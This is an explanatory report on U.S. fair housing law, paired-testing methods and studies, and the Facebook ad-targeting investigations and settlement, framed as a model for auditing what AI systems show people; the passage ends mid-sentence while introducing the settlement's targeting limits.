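# Fair housing enforcement as a template for auditing what AI systems show people

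## Fair housing law and the systems that choose what people see

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 is the main American federal law against discrimination in housing. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the Justice Department, state agencies and private nonprofit groups enforce it. Part of their work is checking whether agents give people the same information, such as whether an agent shows a Black couple the same houses as a white couple, or tells both that an apartment is available. Software now makes many of the same choices. Advertising systems pick which users see a rental ad, listing sites rank homes, and chatbots answer people who ask where they should live. Audits of what AI systems show people could be modeled on the methods investigators developed to catch unequal treatment by human agents, and on researchers' later experiments on Facebook's advertising system.

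The Fair Housing Act was a response to residential segregation. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015), Justice Anthony Kennedy listed some of the practices behind segregation: covenants that barred sales to minorities, lenders who shut minority families out of affluent areas, and real estate agents who steered buyers toward racially uniform neighborhoods. By the 1960s, many cities had mostly Black centers surrounded by mostly white suburbs. A presidential commission on the decade's urban unrest recommended a national law against housing discrimination, and Congress passed one after Martin Luther King Jr.'s death.

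### What the Act forbids

The Act's central provision, *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices* in the U.S. Code, bars anyone it covers from refusing to sell, rent or negotiate because of a protected trait, and from acting to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home for that reason. It also bars different terms or services, such as a higher deposit for one group. A separate clause on advertising covers any notice or statement about a sale or rental that indicates a preference or limitation. Another makes it unlawful to tell someone that an available home is off the market. A neighboring provision extends the ban to mortgage lending, brokerage and appraisal.

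The Act forbids discrimination based on seven characteristics, called protected traits. The 1968 law covered race, color, religion and national origin. Congress added sex in 1974, then disability (the statute's word is "handicap") and familial status in 1988. Familial status covers households with a child under 18, pregnant people and anyone in the process of gaining custody of a child.

Some small owners are exempt from most of these rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair Housing Act* (1989), which contains HUD's reading of the law, the exemptions include an owner who lives in a building of up to four units and rents out the rest, but the advertising ban still applies to that owner. The law thus treats what the public reads separately from who gets the housing, so the Act may let a landlady turn away a family with children but still forbid her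 to print "no children" in the ad.

Steering means directing people toward or away from homes or areas because of a protected trait. The word does not appear in the Act's list, but HUD's regulation forbids restricting a person's choices in ways that tend to perpetuate segregation. Most of the regulation's examples concern what agents tell buyers. An agent steers by exaggerating a neighborhood's drawbacks, leaving out its attractions, or telling buyers they would not be comfortable with the people who live there. Steered buyers are harmed because someone else narrowed their search, even if they end up with a good house.

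The scope of unlawful steering is disputed, especially over schools and crime. In April 2026, *AS Trainor's DCL on Neighborhood Crime Data and School Quality*, a letter from HUD's assistant secretary for fair housing, told the industry that agents do not break the law merely by discussing either subject. *HUD Clarifies Scope of Fair Housing Act's Steering Prohibition*, a summary of the letter by the law firm Cooley, adds that HUD now interprets unlawful steering as requiring intent, and that its assurance covers agents who give such information equally and consistently. That condition is hard to check. An agent who volunteers crime figures only to white clients fails it, but nobody could tell without watching the same agent deal with two different clients.

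### Treatment, impact and the three-step test

Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. A clear example is a landlord who tells a Latino caller that an apartment is taken, then offers it to a white caller an hour later. The plaintiff has to prove a discriminatory intent or motive.

Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. After Hurricane Katrina, St. Bernard Parish in Louisiana passed an ordinance that let owners rent only to blood relatives. The ordinance did not mention race, but the area was 88.3 percent white and 7.6 percent Black, so an owner's relatives were likely to be white, and Black renters from elsewhere had little chance of a lease. A federal court struck the rule down in 2009. *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) lists more ordinary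 targets of such claims, including credit screening, occupancy limits and zoning decisions.

Lower courts had accepted impact claims under the Act for decades before the Supreme Court ruled on them in the 2015 Texas case, usually known as *Inclusive Communities*. Texas distributes federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing, and a Dallas nonprofit argued that the state granted too many credits for housing in Black inner-city areas and too few for housing in white suburbs. The trial court relied on two statistics. The state had approved credits for 49.7 percent of proposed non-elderly units in areas less than 10 percent white, compared with 37.4 percent in areas at least 90 percent white. In the city of Dallas, 92.29 percent of the credit-funded units were in census tracts where less than half the residents were white.

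Texas answered that the Act forbids only what people do "because of" race, so race must be a reason for the action. Five justices disagreed, reading "otherwise make unavailable" to refer to an action's consequences, regardless of intent. They also noted that by 1988 all nine federal appeals courts to consider the question had accepted impact claims, and that Congress left the wording alone when it amended the Act that year. Congress also added exemptions that would be pointless if the Act covered only intentional discrimination. One covers landlords who reject people convicted of making or distributing drugs, although a conviction is already a nonracial reason to reject someone. Justice Clarence Thomas, one of four dissenters, writing about the employment law on which the majority had modeled its reading, argued that punishing effects alone deletes the words "because of" from the statute.

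The majority limited its holding. A plaintiff cannot rely on a statistical gap alone and must identify a policy that causes it. The law targets only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", and the majority suggested that the Texas suit itself might be only a dispute over which of two reasonable housing policies to follow. It also said that courts should prefer race-neutral remedies, because racial quotas could raise constitutional problems. An auditor who finds that few Black users saw an ad therefore has the start of a claim, but must still trace the gap to something the defendant did.

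HUD's regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Discriminatory effect prohibited*, turns impact claims into a test of three steps, and the burden of proof changes hands at each:

1. The plaintiff proves that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest. The justification needs evidence and may not be speculative.
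3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interest with a less discriminatory effect.

The Supreme Court described this framework in 2015 but, as HUD (2023) acknowledged, declined to decide which standards and burdens apply. The regulation was still in force in July 2026, although HUD (2026) had proposed in January to repeal it and leave the test to the courts.

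### How a postal code can stand in for race

A proxy is a feature that predicts a protected trait without being one itself. HUD (2024) gave the standard example, ZIP code as a proxy for race, in its guidance on digital housing ads. NLIHC (2026), a low-income housing coalition, reported that HUD withdrew the guidance effective September 2025. The withdrawn guidance is still a clear account of how these systems work.

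In a hypothetical city of 10,000 renters, half are white and half are Black. The city has two postal codes: North has 4,000 white and 1,000 Black renters, and South has the reverse. A landlord with a building in North advertises only to people who live in North. The ad can reach 80 percent of the city's white renters but only 20 percent of its Black renters, although the landlord never asked about anyone's race. Postal code is an imperfect proxy for race, since 1,000 Black renters live in North, but Black renters are still only a quarter as likely as white renters to be in the audience. The gap comes from existing residential segregation, and the same rule would produce no gap if each postal code were half white and half Black.

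In the first of the three steps, the plaintiff shows the gap and the rule that causes it. Suppose the landlord then proves, in the second step, a real need to find tenants who live close by. In the third, the plaintiff might propose replacing the postal code with a radius around the building. If the circle takes in all of North and half of South's renters of each race, it covers 90 percent of white renters and 60 percent of Black renters. The gap falls from 60 percentage points to 30 and the landlord still reaches everyone nearby, so the postal code rule becomes hard to defend.

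The legal category would change if the landlord had picked North because it is white. Using the postal code that way would be disparate treatment, and HUD's 2024 guidance counted deciding by proxy as a form of intentional discrimination. Proxies are also hard to remove. The guidance listed language spoken, purchases of diapers and cribs, and engagement with culturally specific media as examples, and it warned that several features in a complex model can act together as a proxy. Deleting the race field, or even the postal code, may therefore change very little.

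### Four stages at which a system decides

A proxy can enter at several points between a vacant home and a person who might want it. These points differ in who makes the choice and how much of that choice an outsider can see.

**Targeting** is the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad. The advertiser picks categories such as age, location or interests, or uploads a list of customers, and may ask the platform to find more people like those on the list. The platform shares in the choice because it sets the options and does the matching. The eligible audience is the recently active users who fit the advertiser's choices. In an example from HUD's guidance, an agent uploads the names of everyone who came to a nearby open house. If all of them were white, only white people can see the new ad, whatever the agent intended. Anyone who opens an advertiser's account can see the available options,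 but normally not which ones another advertiser chose.

**Delivery** is the platform's choice of which eligible users see an ad. A screen has room for only a few ads, so the platform holds an auction for each space and considers both the advertiser's bid and a prediction of whether the user will click. The eligible users who see the ad at least once are its actual audience. In another of HUD's illustrations, a mortgage lender targets a whole metropolitan area to avoid excluding anyone. The system predicts clicks from income, past behavior and the home purchases of friends and neighbors, and shows the ad only in wealthier and whiter districts. The audience is skewed even though the lender did nothing wrong in targeting the ad. An outsider can buy an ad and read the platform's summary of who saw it, but cannot see the predictions or the rival bids.

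**Ranking** puts a list in order. When a person searches a listing site for two-bedroom apartments, the site's operator uses a formula, written or trained by its engineers, to order the 300 matches. The apartment in ninetieth place is still available, but few people will scroll that far. An outsider can read the whole order and compare it with what a second account gets for the same search, but can't see the scores behind it. HUD's regulation forbids limiting information about suitably priced homes because of a protected trait, but its drafters had human agents in mind in 1989, and it does not address the order of a list.

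A chatbot is **writing a recommendation** when someone asks for a good neighborhood for a young family and it names four, with reasons. Responsibility is most widely spread here. A developer trained the model, another company may have supplied the instructions and the listings, the user's wording shapes the answer, and no person picked the four names. Yet the output is unusually easy to inspect, because anyone can read the full answer and then resend the request with one detail changed. An ad buyer can't run that test on a single member of the audience. The user still can't see which places the model passed over or what answers other people received. HUD's guidance dealt only with targeting and delivery. Its older examples of steering are closer to this case, since a chatbot can leave out a neighborhood's attractions or play up its drawbacks much as an agent can.

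Preventing discrimination at one stage of a system does not prevent it at the next. In its guidance on ads, HUD said that limiting targeting options gives no protection against discrimination in ad delivery.

### Why nobody complains

People cannot complain about housing options they don't know they missed. An applicant rejected by a landlord at least knows that the apartment exists and that the application was refused. A buyer steered by an agent has seen some houses and may wonder about the others. But a user who is never shown a housing ad has no event to report, and the advertiser may not know that the user was left out. Someone who asks a chatbot to suggest neighborhoods gets a helpful answer, with no sign that a person with a different name got a better one.

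Complaint counts are a poor guide to this kind of harm. The *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance, a coalition of private enforcement groups, found that those groups and the Justice Department processed 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. The alliance warns against reading the fall as good news, because funding cuts had forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce services. More than 55 percent of the complaints concerned disability, perhaps partly because disability disputes often begin with a request, and a tenant who asks for a ramp and is refused knows what happened. Selective showing involves no such refusal. The difference in treatment comes to light only when someone compares two people's experiences, which is why fair housing groups came to rely on matched testers.

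## Paired testing: how matched testers detect unequal treatment

A paired test compares how a landlord or agent treats two testers who are alike in every relevant way except one protected trait. The testers pose as home seekers and ask for the same kind of home. *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?* (Oh and Yinger, 2015), a review of the method, reports that scholars and community groups ran the first housing tests together in the 1950s. Fair housing groups later refined the method to gather evidence for lawsuits, and between 1977 and 2012 HUD paid for four national studies. Enforcement and research tests follow the same basic protocol, but investigators and researchers choose their targets differently and can draw different conclusions.

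### How a test runs

A coordinator first chooses a provider to test. Researchers who want to describe a whole market select advertisements at random, and each ad becomes one test. HUD's contractors took their ads from metropolitan newspapers in 1977 and from a rotating list of websites in 2012. An enforcement group chooses places where it suspects discrimination, such as a building that has drawn complaints, and may test the same place several times.

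The coordinator then matches two testers, who for a rental test might be two women in their thirties, one Black and one white. Each gets a script with a job, a salary and a household that comfortably qualify her for the advertised apartment. The two scripts are nearly the same, though they change from ad to ad. Coordinators usually give the minority tester a slightly higher income, so a landlord who treats her worse can't blame her finances.

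In training, both testers learn to ask about the advertised home and then about similar ones, to see as many homes as possible, and to volunteer no other preferences. If a tester says she likes lively neighborhoods, the agent has an innocent reason to offer her different homes, which spoils the test. Some coordinators don't tell testers what the study is about or that they have a partner. HUD's researchers did tell them in 1989 and 2000, since anyone who saw the racial mix in the training room might have guessed. The 2000 training also prepared testers for hostility. In 1989, an agent reacted visibly when a Black tester got out of a car, and the agent then jumped into another car and drove off.

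The testers contact the provider separately. The visits are close enough together that the same homes should be available, but far enough apart not to look suspicious. In most studies a random draw decides who goes first, because someone else may rent or buy a home between visits. In HUD's 1977 study the Black tester always went first in rental tests and the white tester in sales tests. A home that went off the market between visits could hide discrimination against Black renters and exaggerate discrimination against Black buyers.

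After the visit, each tester fills in a report form alone, without knowing what happened to the other, which keeps one tester's account from influencing the other's. A manager usually reviews the form with each tester to catch mistakes. Only a comparison of the two forms shows whether the provider treated the testers differently.

### What testers record

The simplest outcomes are whether the provider agreed to an appointment and whether anything was available. Testers also count the homes the agent mentioned and those the agent showed them, and they note the rent, deposit, fees and lease length. In sales tests, they collect addresses so that researchers can look up the neighborhoods, and they record any offer of help with a mortgage. Research forms use fixed answers that can be added up across thousands of tests. Enforcement testers write a fuller account, including the agent's remarks.

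*Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013), the report on HUD's fourth national study, gives examples of unequal treatment. One agent showed a white tester the two-bedroom apartment he had asked about and a one-bedroom, and gave him application information for both. Two hours later, a Hispanic tester came to the same office and was told that nothing was available. In a sales test, an agent refused to meet a Black tester until she had talked to a lender, but made an appointment with her white partner without raising the subject. Another agent advised a white tester against living in South Albuquerque because it had "too many Hispanics".

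It is harder to turn many outcomes into one verdict. An agent might show the white tester more apartments but quote the minority tester a lower rent. Researchers have tried three solutions, which Turner and James (2015), in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement*, describe:

- Count any advantage. The test above then favors both testers, and every added outcome gives chance another opportunity to produce a difference.
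- Count only tests in which all the advantages go to one tester. This removes some accidents but still leaves more minority-favored tests than pure discrimination would produce.
- Rank the outcomes, so that seeing more apartments outweighs better information about fees. With a long list of outcomes, chance creeps back in.

HUD's 2012 researchers stopped giving a single verdict. They reported seven outcomes separately and summarized them with the average differences between testers in the number of homes recommended and the number shown.

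### Gross and net measures

The gross measure is the share of pairs in which the provider favored the white tester. It includes accidental differences in treatment. For example, an agent in a hurry may show the last client of the day fewer apartments, whoever that client is. The net measure subtracts the share of pairs in which the provider favored the minority tester, which cancels out the accidents if they hurt both groups equally often.

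In a hypothetical study of 100 pairs, providers favor the white tester in 30, the minority tester in 18 and neither in 52. The gross measure is 30 percent and the net measure is 12 percentage points.

McNemar's test, a standard statistical test for matched pairs, shows how easily chance could produce a gap of that size. It sets aside the 52 ties. If race made no difference, each of the other 48 pairs would be like a coin toss, with about 24 expected to go each way. The statistic is the squared difference between the two counts, divided by their sum:

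(30 − 18)² ÷ (30 + 18) = 144 ÷ 48 = 3.0

The p-value is about 0.08, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 8 percent of the time. Many researchers require less than 5 percent, which corresponds to a statistic above 3.84. HUD's 2012 report used a looser limit of 10 percent, which this result would meet. With 400 pairs and the same percentages, the statistic would be 12.0 and the p-value about 0.0005.

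The net measure can also be too low. If an agent deliberately keeps white clients away from homes in Black neighborhoods, that is steering too, but the test counts as minority-favored and is subtracted as if the difference were due to chance. Researchers therefore describe the net measure as a lower bound on discrimination against minority home seekers.

In the 2000 study, HUD's researchers tried to find out how much of the minority-favored treatment was random. In two metropolitan areas they sent three testers to each provider. Two of the three were the same race, so any difference in how those two were treated had nothing to do with race. Turner and James report no convincing evidence that minority-favored treatment was more common than differences between same-race testers, which suggests that most or all of it was random. The sample was small, but this is the best evidence for preferring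 the net measure.

### Why one pair can support a lawsuit but not a market estimate

A trial court decides what one defendant did to particular people, so one pair of testers can be enough if the facts are clear. If a landlord tells a Black tester at two o'clock that an apartment is gone and offers it to a white tester at three, few innocent explanations are plausible. The landlord could still claim, for example, that another applicant withdrew at half past two.

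A difference in the number of listings is weaker evidence, because an agent's effort varies from day to day. Enforcement groups normally repeat the test to see whether the pattern holds.

Sending one pair of testers to one landlord shows almost nothing about discrimination across a city. It is a sample of one, and the testing group may have picked that landlord because of complaints. A market estimate needs many randomly chosen providers and an identical procedure for each. Researchers therefore usually visit each provider once and can't follow up on a suspicious answer, so their tests are poor evidence against any one provider. Under the contracts for HUD's recent studies, nobody may use an individual result as evidence in a lawsuit, although HUD can use it to decide where to test next.

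### HUD's 2012 national study

The 2012 study consisted of 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas, 4,838 for rentals and 3,209 for sales, according to HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014). Each pair had one white tester and one Black, Hispanic or Asian tester of the same gender and similar age. Researchers at the Urban Institute, a policy research organization, randomly selected the ads for these tests from housing websites.

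Providers rarely shut anyone out. In about 95 percent of the rental pairs, both testers got an appointment, and when both met an agent, they almost always heard of at least one available home. The differences came afterwards, in how many homes each tester heard about and saw. Pitingolo and Ross (2015), in *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012*, give the breakdown for rentals:

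| Outcome and minority tester | White tester favored | Minority tester favored | Net measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told about more homes: Black | 27.5% | 18.5% | 9.0 |
| Told about more homes: Hispanic | 29.1% | 16.2% | 12.8 |
| Told about more homes: Asian | 27.0% | 18.1% | 8.8 |
| Shown more homes: Black | 16.9% | 14.1% | 2.8 |
| Shown more homes: Hispanic | 18.9% | 12.9% | 6.0 |
| Shown more homes: Asian | 20.4% | 14.9% | 5.5 |

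(Some net figures differ slightly from the subtraction because of rounding.)

On the gross measure, more than a quarter of rental agents told the white tester about more homes than the Black tester, but the net measure is a third of that. On average, Black testers heard about one fewer home than white testers for every five visits.

The gaps were larger in sales. Black buyers learned of 17.0 percent fewer homes than their white partners and saw 17.7 percent fewer. Asian buyers learned of 15.5 percent fewer and saw 18.8 percent fewer. Hispanic buyers did about as well as their white partners, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

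Outright refusal has become much rarer since 1977, but agents still show minority buyers fewer homes, the kind of discrimination a buyer is least likely to notice. In rental tests, the net measure for whether the advertised home was available to Black testers fell from 19 points in 1977 to zero in 2012. For Black buyers, the net measure for seeing fewer homes than the white tester was 10 points in 1977 and 9 points in 2012. These comparisons are rough because the testing methods changed.

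The study probably understates discrimination. Its testers were plainly well qualified, and an applicant with a weaker credit record might do worse. It also stopped at the inquiry stage, because testers can't legally submit false rental or loan applications.

Paired tests may also miss some discrimination because agents who discriminate may avoid advertising widely. Pitingolo and Ross partly addressed this by giving more weight to tests in areas where more homes had recently changed hands, and the estimates hardly changed. But reweighting can't account for agents who never advertise on the sampled sites. In the 2000 study, researchers tested a limited sample of neighborhood-level ads and found substantially worse treatment of Black buyers than in the newspaper sample, though not of Black renters. In *Changing Contexts and New Directions for the Use of Testing*, Freiberg and Squires (2015)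 also found, through investigations around New York City, that some providers had changed their behavior to avoid being caught.

### What the same tests show about steering

In the 2012 results on steering, the average neighborhood recommended to white buyers was less than 2 percentage points whiter than the average recommended to their Black or Asian partners. The average gap was small partly because differences in opposite directions offset each other. White buyers were more likely than their partners to see homes in whiter neighborhoods, and when they did, the white share of residents differed by about 17 points. When minority buyers saw homes in the whiter neighborhoods, the difference was 14 to 15 points.

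But neighborhoods differ in more than racial composition. Christensen and Timmins (2022), in *Sorting or Steering*, combined HUD's test records with detailed neighborhood data and concluded that agents steered minority buyers toward places with less economic opportunity and more crime and pollution. This is compatible with HUD's small average. Two neighborhoods can each be 70 percent white while only one is next to a highway, and a researcher who looks up only the racial makeup would miss that difference.

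The evidence for steering is firmer than any single estimate of how much it changes a buyer's neighborhood. Chen, Gangji and colleagues (2024), in *The Many Misspellings of Albuquerque*, reran the original analysis and found two errors. The analysis controlled for city, but misspellings and inconsistent capitals in the city names made the software treat one city as several. The variable for people of color also grouped testers recorded as "other" with white testers. Correcting either error changed several major results. Most effects became smaller, and some for Black testers lost statistical significance, while some for Hispanic testers gained it. Chen and colleagues still supported the general finding of substantial discrimination, a point Christensen and Timmins (2024) stressed in *Response to "The Many Misspellings of Albuquerque"*.

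*The Damages and Distortions from Discrimination in the Rental Housing Market* (Christensen and Timmins, 2023) estimates that the choices renters lose to discrimination amount to a loss equivalent to 4.4 percent of annual income for Black renters and 3.5 percent for Hispanic renters. The estimates combine experiments in five cities with a model of how people choose neighborhoods. They depend on the model as well as the experiments because nobody can directly observe what a renter would have paid for a home she never saw.

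### Newsday's investigation on Long Island

In November 2019 the newspaper Newsday published the results of a three-year test of real estate agents in one of the most segregated suburban areas in the United States. It trained 25 testers with help from the Fair Housing Justice Center, a testing group in New York, and fitted them with hidden cameras. Reporter Keith Herbert told WBUR (2019) that the paper ran more than 100 tests and counted 86 of them. The reporters spent months checking the footage and threw out tests in which the two testers' stories varied even slightly, according to Editor & Publisher's *Newsday Investigation Finds Evidence of Unequal Treatment Among House Buyers*.

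For Newsday's *Long Island Divided*, reporters sent the suspicious cases to two fair housing experts, with transcripts of relevant remarks and maps of the listings. A test counted as evidence of unequal treatment only if both experts independently saw signs of a violation. They did so in 49 percent of the tests with Black testers, 39 percent with Hispanic testers and 19 percent with Asian testers. In 21 of the 86 tests, differences in the locations of the listings suggested steering. Agents gave white testers an average of 39 listings and their Black partners 26, but gave Hispanic testers and their white partners an average of 42 each.

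Newsday's 49 percent is not directly comparable to HUD's net figures. It is closer to a gross measure because the paper did not subtract tests that went the other way, although requiring two experts to agree probably removed many trivial differences. The figure also represents only 19 of 39 tests, so even if Newsday had drawn its agents at random, sampling error alone would leave a range of roughly 33 to 64 percent. Newsday tested each agent only once and acknowledged that a single result gives little insight into an agent's general conduct.

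Still, by early 2024 New York State had penalized 15 of the 36 agents whose conduct the experts had questioned, Newsday reported. The state revoked three licenses and suspended seven. Some of the penalized agents had demanded mortgage preapproval only from minority testers. In one of the cases that failed, an agent had given a white tester 18 listings in Plainview and Syosset and none in Huntington, which has a large Hispanic school population. The Hispanic tester got more than 60 listings in Huntington and seven in the other two places. The judge dismissed the charges because the state's investigator had not interviewed the testers or supplied photos of them, and so had not proved that the agent knew one of them was Hispanic.

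An investigator has to document the identity cue, meaning whatever tells the agent about the tester's protected trait. In HUD's 2012 study, independent coders guessed each tester's race from a name and a voice recording, and other coders also had a photograph. Agents showed fewer rental homes to minority testers whom the coders could identify as Black, Hispanic or Asian than to those whom the coders took for white. A test with a weak cue may therefore find equal treatment only because the agent noticed no difference between the testers.

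### Can two testers ever be alike?

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman argued that traits the coordinator hasn't matched could seriously distort paired tests, in a direction nobody can predict. For example, one tester may be friendlier or more confident than the other. That difference will look like discrimination if the white tester usually has the advantage, and it can hide real discrimination if the minority tester usually does.

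Their objection also covers groups that are equal on average, because a difference in how much testers vary can produce a false gap. Suppose every landlord adds up an applicant's finances and manner into a score, and offers a viewing to anyone above a fixed bar. The scripts put all the testers' finances one point above the bar. Manner adds or subtracts points and averages zero in both groups, but it varies more among the minority testers, with a standard deviation of 2 points compared with 1 for the white testers. If manner is normally distributed, 84 percent of the white testers and 69 percent of the minority testers get a viewing, a gap of 15 percentage points even though the landlords applied one rule to everyone. If the scripts instead put the testers' finances one point below the bar, the gap reverses, and 16 percent of white testers and 31 percent of minority testers get a viewing.

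John Yinger, who had worked on HUD's 1989 study, replied that such traits were unlikely to matter much in housing, because agents ask about few things at a first meeting and coordinators can match testers on nearly all of them. Some evidence for this comes from the 2000 study, in which researchers recorded testers' real characteristics, such as income and education, and found that controlling for them had little effect on the results. Testers could still have differed in something nobody recorded, such as manner. Testers who know a study's purpose may also behave differently because they expect discrimination. Strict scripts reduce this problem but can't eliminate it.

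Correspondence studies go further by replacing testers with e-mails. A researcher writes several versions of an inquiry about a rental ad, then randomly chooses which version to send and which name to sign. The name signals race or ethnicity, and the random choice keeps differences in charm or confidence from systematically favoring one group. The researcher compares how often each group gets a reply or an invitation to a viewing. Some studies send each landlord a matched pair of e-mails. Others send each landlord only one and compare group averages, which makes landlords less likely to notice the experiment but requires a larger sample and gives no gross measure.

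In one such study, Ali Ahmed and Mats Hammarstedt sent 1,500 e-mails about 500 rental homes in Sweden in 2007. Men with Arabic names were 21 to 26 percentage points less likely than men with Swedish names to be invited to further contact or a showing, according to Oh and Yinger's published correction to their review. HUD also used e-mail to study the treatment of same-sex couples, using 6,833 matched pairs in 50 American housing markets. Landlords treated the heterosexual couple better in 15.9 percent of the tests involving gay men and 15.6 percent of those involving lesbians. The net measures were smaller, and only the one for gay men was statistically significant.

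These studies avoid the problem of differences between testers, but they address a narrower question. Most of them end with the landlord's first reply, and HUD's 2012 results suggest that much of the remaining discrimination comes later, when an agent decides how many homes to mention. A name can also suggest social class or immigrant status as well as ethnicity, so the researcher knows that the name changed the reply but not exactly what the landlord inferred from it. Heckman and Siegelman's second problem can also persist if landlords believe applicants in one group vary more than those in the other. Researchers have since adapted the approach to software, using paired ads on Facebook and paired requests to chatbots.

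### The right to sue, and the money to test

In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a tester who is lied to about available housing because of her race can sue, even if she expected the lie and never intended to rent or buy. Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, had asked a Virginia company about apartments and was told it had none, while a white tester was told about vacancies. The Court reasoned that the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing, so the lie itself was an injury. The white tester had been told the truth and had no claim of that kind.

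The Court also allowed the fair housing group behind the tests to sue, because the group alleged that the company's steering had damaged its counseling and referral work and drained its resources. The Court narrowed that part of the ruling in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), where it called *Havens* an unusual case and said that an organization can't gain the right to sue merely by spending money to oppose what a defendant does.

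Landlords also objected that testing is entrapment. Turner and James answer that testers ask only what any customer would ask at a first inquiry, and that agents who respond are doing their normal work.

Testing still needs money for coordinators, training and fieldwork, and private groups depend heavily on HUD grants. In 2013, Turner and colleagues urged HUD to encourage those groups to test more without waiting for complaints, particularly in the sales market. In February 2025, HUD canceled 78 grants to 66 groups. Four of them sued, and a federal judge in Massachusetts temporarily restored the money in March. He lifted his order in April after the Supreme Court sided with the government in a similar dispute over education grants. Funding cuts led to the temporary closures that the National Fair Housing Alliance reported in 2026.

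In 2023 New York's governor committed $2.2 million to tests around the state, and the attorney general began a $3 million program paid for by fees on real estate licenses. Jacob Faber, a sociologist at New York University, welcomed the industry's contribution but told Newsday that the government would never have enough resources to test everywhere all the time. He proposed requiring agents to report the demographics of their clients, as mortgage lenders already do, so that regulators could look for unequal treatment without sending anyone undercover.

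## Ad targeting and the proxies that survived its restriction

A paired test shows how a landlord treats people who inquire. But on Facebook, a landlord could screen people out before they inquired, by choosing which users could see the ad. Until late 2017, the company's menus let advertisers exclude people by what amounted to race. Later restrictions removed the obvious ways of doing this but left others.

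### How an advertiser chose an audience

A Facebook advertiser first set a location, which could be a whole country, a single ZIP code or a circle around a pin on the map, and then an age range and gender. The advertiser could then choose demographics, interests and behaviors from a menu, and either show the ad only to people in a category or hide it from them. In October 2016, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported in *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race* that it had found nearly 50,000 categories into which Facebook sorted its users.

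Facebook called some of these categories "ethnic affinities", among them African American, Asian American and Hispanic. It assigned them based on the pages and posts a person had liked, without asking the person's race, and therefore maintained that affinity was not race, although it listed the categories under "Demographics". The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Civil Rights Advocates Settle Lawsuit with Facebook* (2019) points out that the menus had no matching option for excluding white users.

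Advertisers could also upload a list of customers' names, e-mail addresses or phone numbers, which Facebook matched to accounts. They could advertise to the people on the list or use it as the source for a lookalike audience. To build one, Facebook's software searched a chosen country for the people most similar to those on the list and returned between 1 and 10 percent of the population. A landlord with a few hundred tenants could thus advertise to millions of strangers who resembled them, without specifying which traits they shared. If nearly all the tenants were white, race could be one of those traits.

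### ProPublica's test purchases

In 2016, ProPublica's reporters bought a Facebook ad aimed at house hunters and excluded anyone with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinity. Facebook approved it in 15 minutes. ProPublica later clarified that the ad was not for a home, though the reporters had placed it in Facebook's housing categories. A Facebook manager defended exclusion as a normal marketing tool. For example, an advertiser might exclude the Hispanic group from an English-language campaign to compare its performance with that of a Spanish one.

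Newspapers had already dealt with discriminatory housing ads, mostly by screening the text. The New York Times agreed to review ads after a successful Fair Housing Act suit in 1989. Its software rejects phrases such as "no kids" and flags possible code words, such as "near churches", for a person to check. This screening would not catch a landlord on Facebook who wrote an innocent ad but discriminated through the audience settings, which readers could not see.

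Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook promised in November 2016 to disable ethnic affinities for housing, job and credit ads. In February 2017, Facebook announced a system for catching discriminatory ads. In November 2017, ProPublica repeated its earlier test with an ad for a fictional apartment, again targeting New Yorkers aged 18 to 65 who were house hunting and excluding the three ethnic affinities. Facebook approved the ad within minutes. It had renamed the category "multicultural affinity" and moved it from "Demographics" to "Behaviors".

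The reporters bought dozens of rental ads, hiding them from groups such as Jews, Spanish speakers, mothers of high school kids and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every ad within three minutes, except the one that excluded people interested in Islam, which took 22. The reporters limited another ad to Brooklyn ZIP codes where more than half the residents were non-Hispanic white, and Facebook's ad portal rated their audience selection "great". Facebook never showed them the promised screen where advertisers would certify that they were obeying the law. It blamed a technical failure and said its system had flagged millions of other ads.

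ProPublica normally forbids its reporters to pose as someone else. It explained in *Why We Had to Buy Racist, Sexist, Xenophobic, Ableist and Otherwise Awful Facebook Ads* that it made an exception because it saw no other way to test the system. It canceled each ad once Facebook had accepted it, so the purchases showed what Facebook would approve but not who would have seen the ads. They weren't paired tests, because there was no second buyer to compare, but one buyer was enough to test approval, just as one caller can find out whether a newspaper will print "no children".

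Test purchases also can't show how many landlords used the same menus. Some evidence of actual use comes from a 20-month investigation that the Washington State attorney general's office finished in 2018. The office found real advertisers who had targeted people by ethnic affinity, according to Jinyan Zang's *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*.

### The lawsuit and the 2019 settlement

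Days after the second investigation, Facebook stopped letting advertisers exclude users by multicultural affinity, as Fortune's *Facebook Suspends Ad Targeting That Allows for Discrimination* (2017) reported. The National Fair Housing Alliance and member groups in New York, San Antonio and Miami then tested the remaining targeting options by inventing housing companies and buying ads over several months, until late February 2018. ProPublica (2018) reported that Facebook now blocked the groups from excluding users by race, but still let them hide housing ads from "soccer moms", parents of teenagers, and users with an interest in disabled parking permits or in Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network. ProPublica's reporters were also able to exclude users with an interest in Telemundo, which is a proxy for ethnicity.

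The groups sued in March 2018. Facebook called the suit meritless, but in March 2019 it settled this case and four others about housing, job and credit ads, so no court ruled on the merits. The settlement with the four housing groups was worth $2.45 million, according to their law firm (ECBAWM, 2019). HUD filed its own charge against Facebook nine days later, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2019), which had represented plaintiffs in one of the other cases.

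Under the settlement's terms, which the ACLU published as *Programmatic Relief*, Facebook had to build a separate portal for the three kinds of ads, with these limits on targeting:

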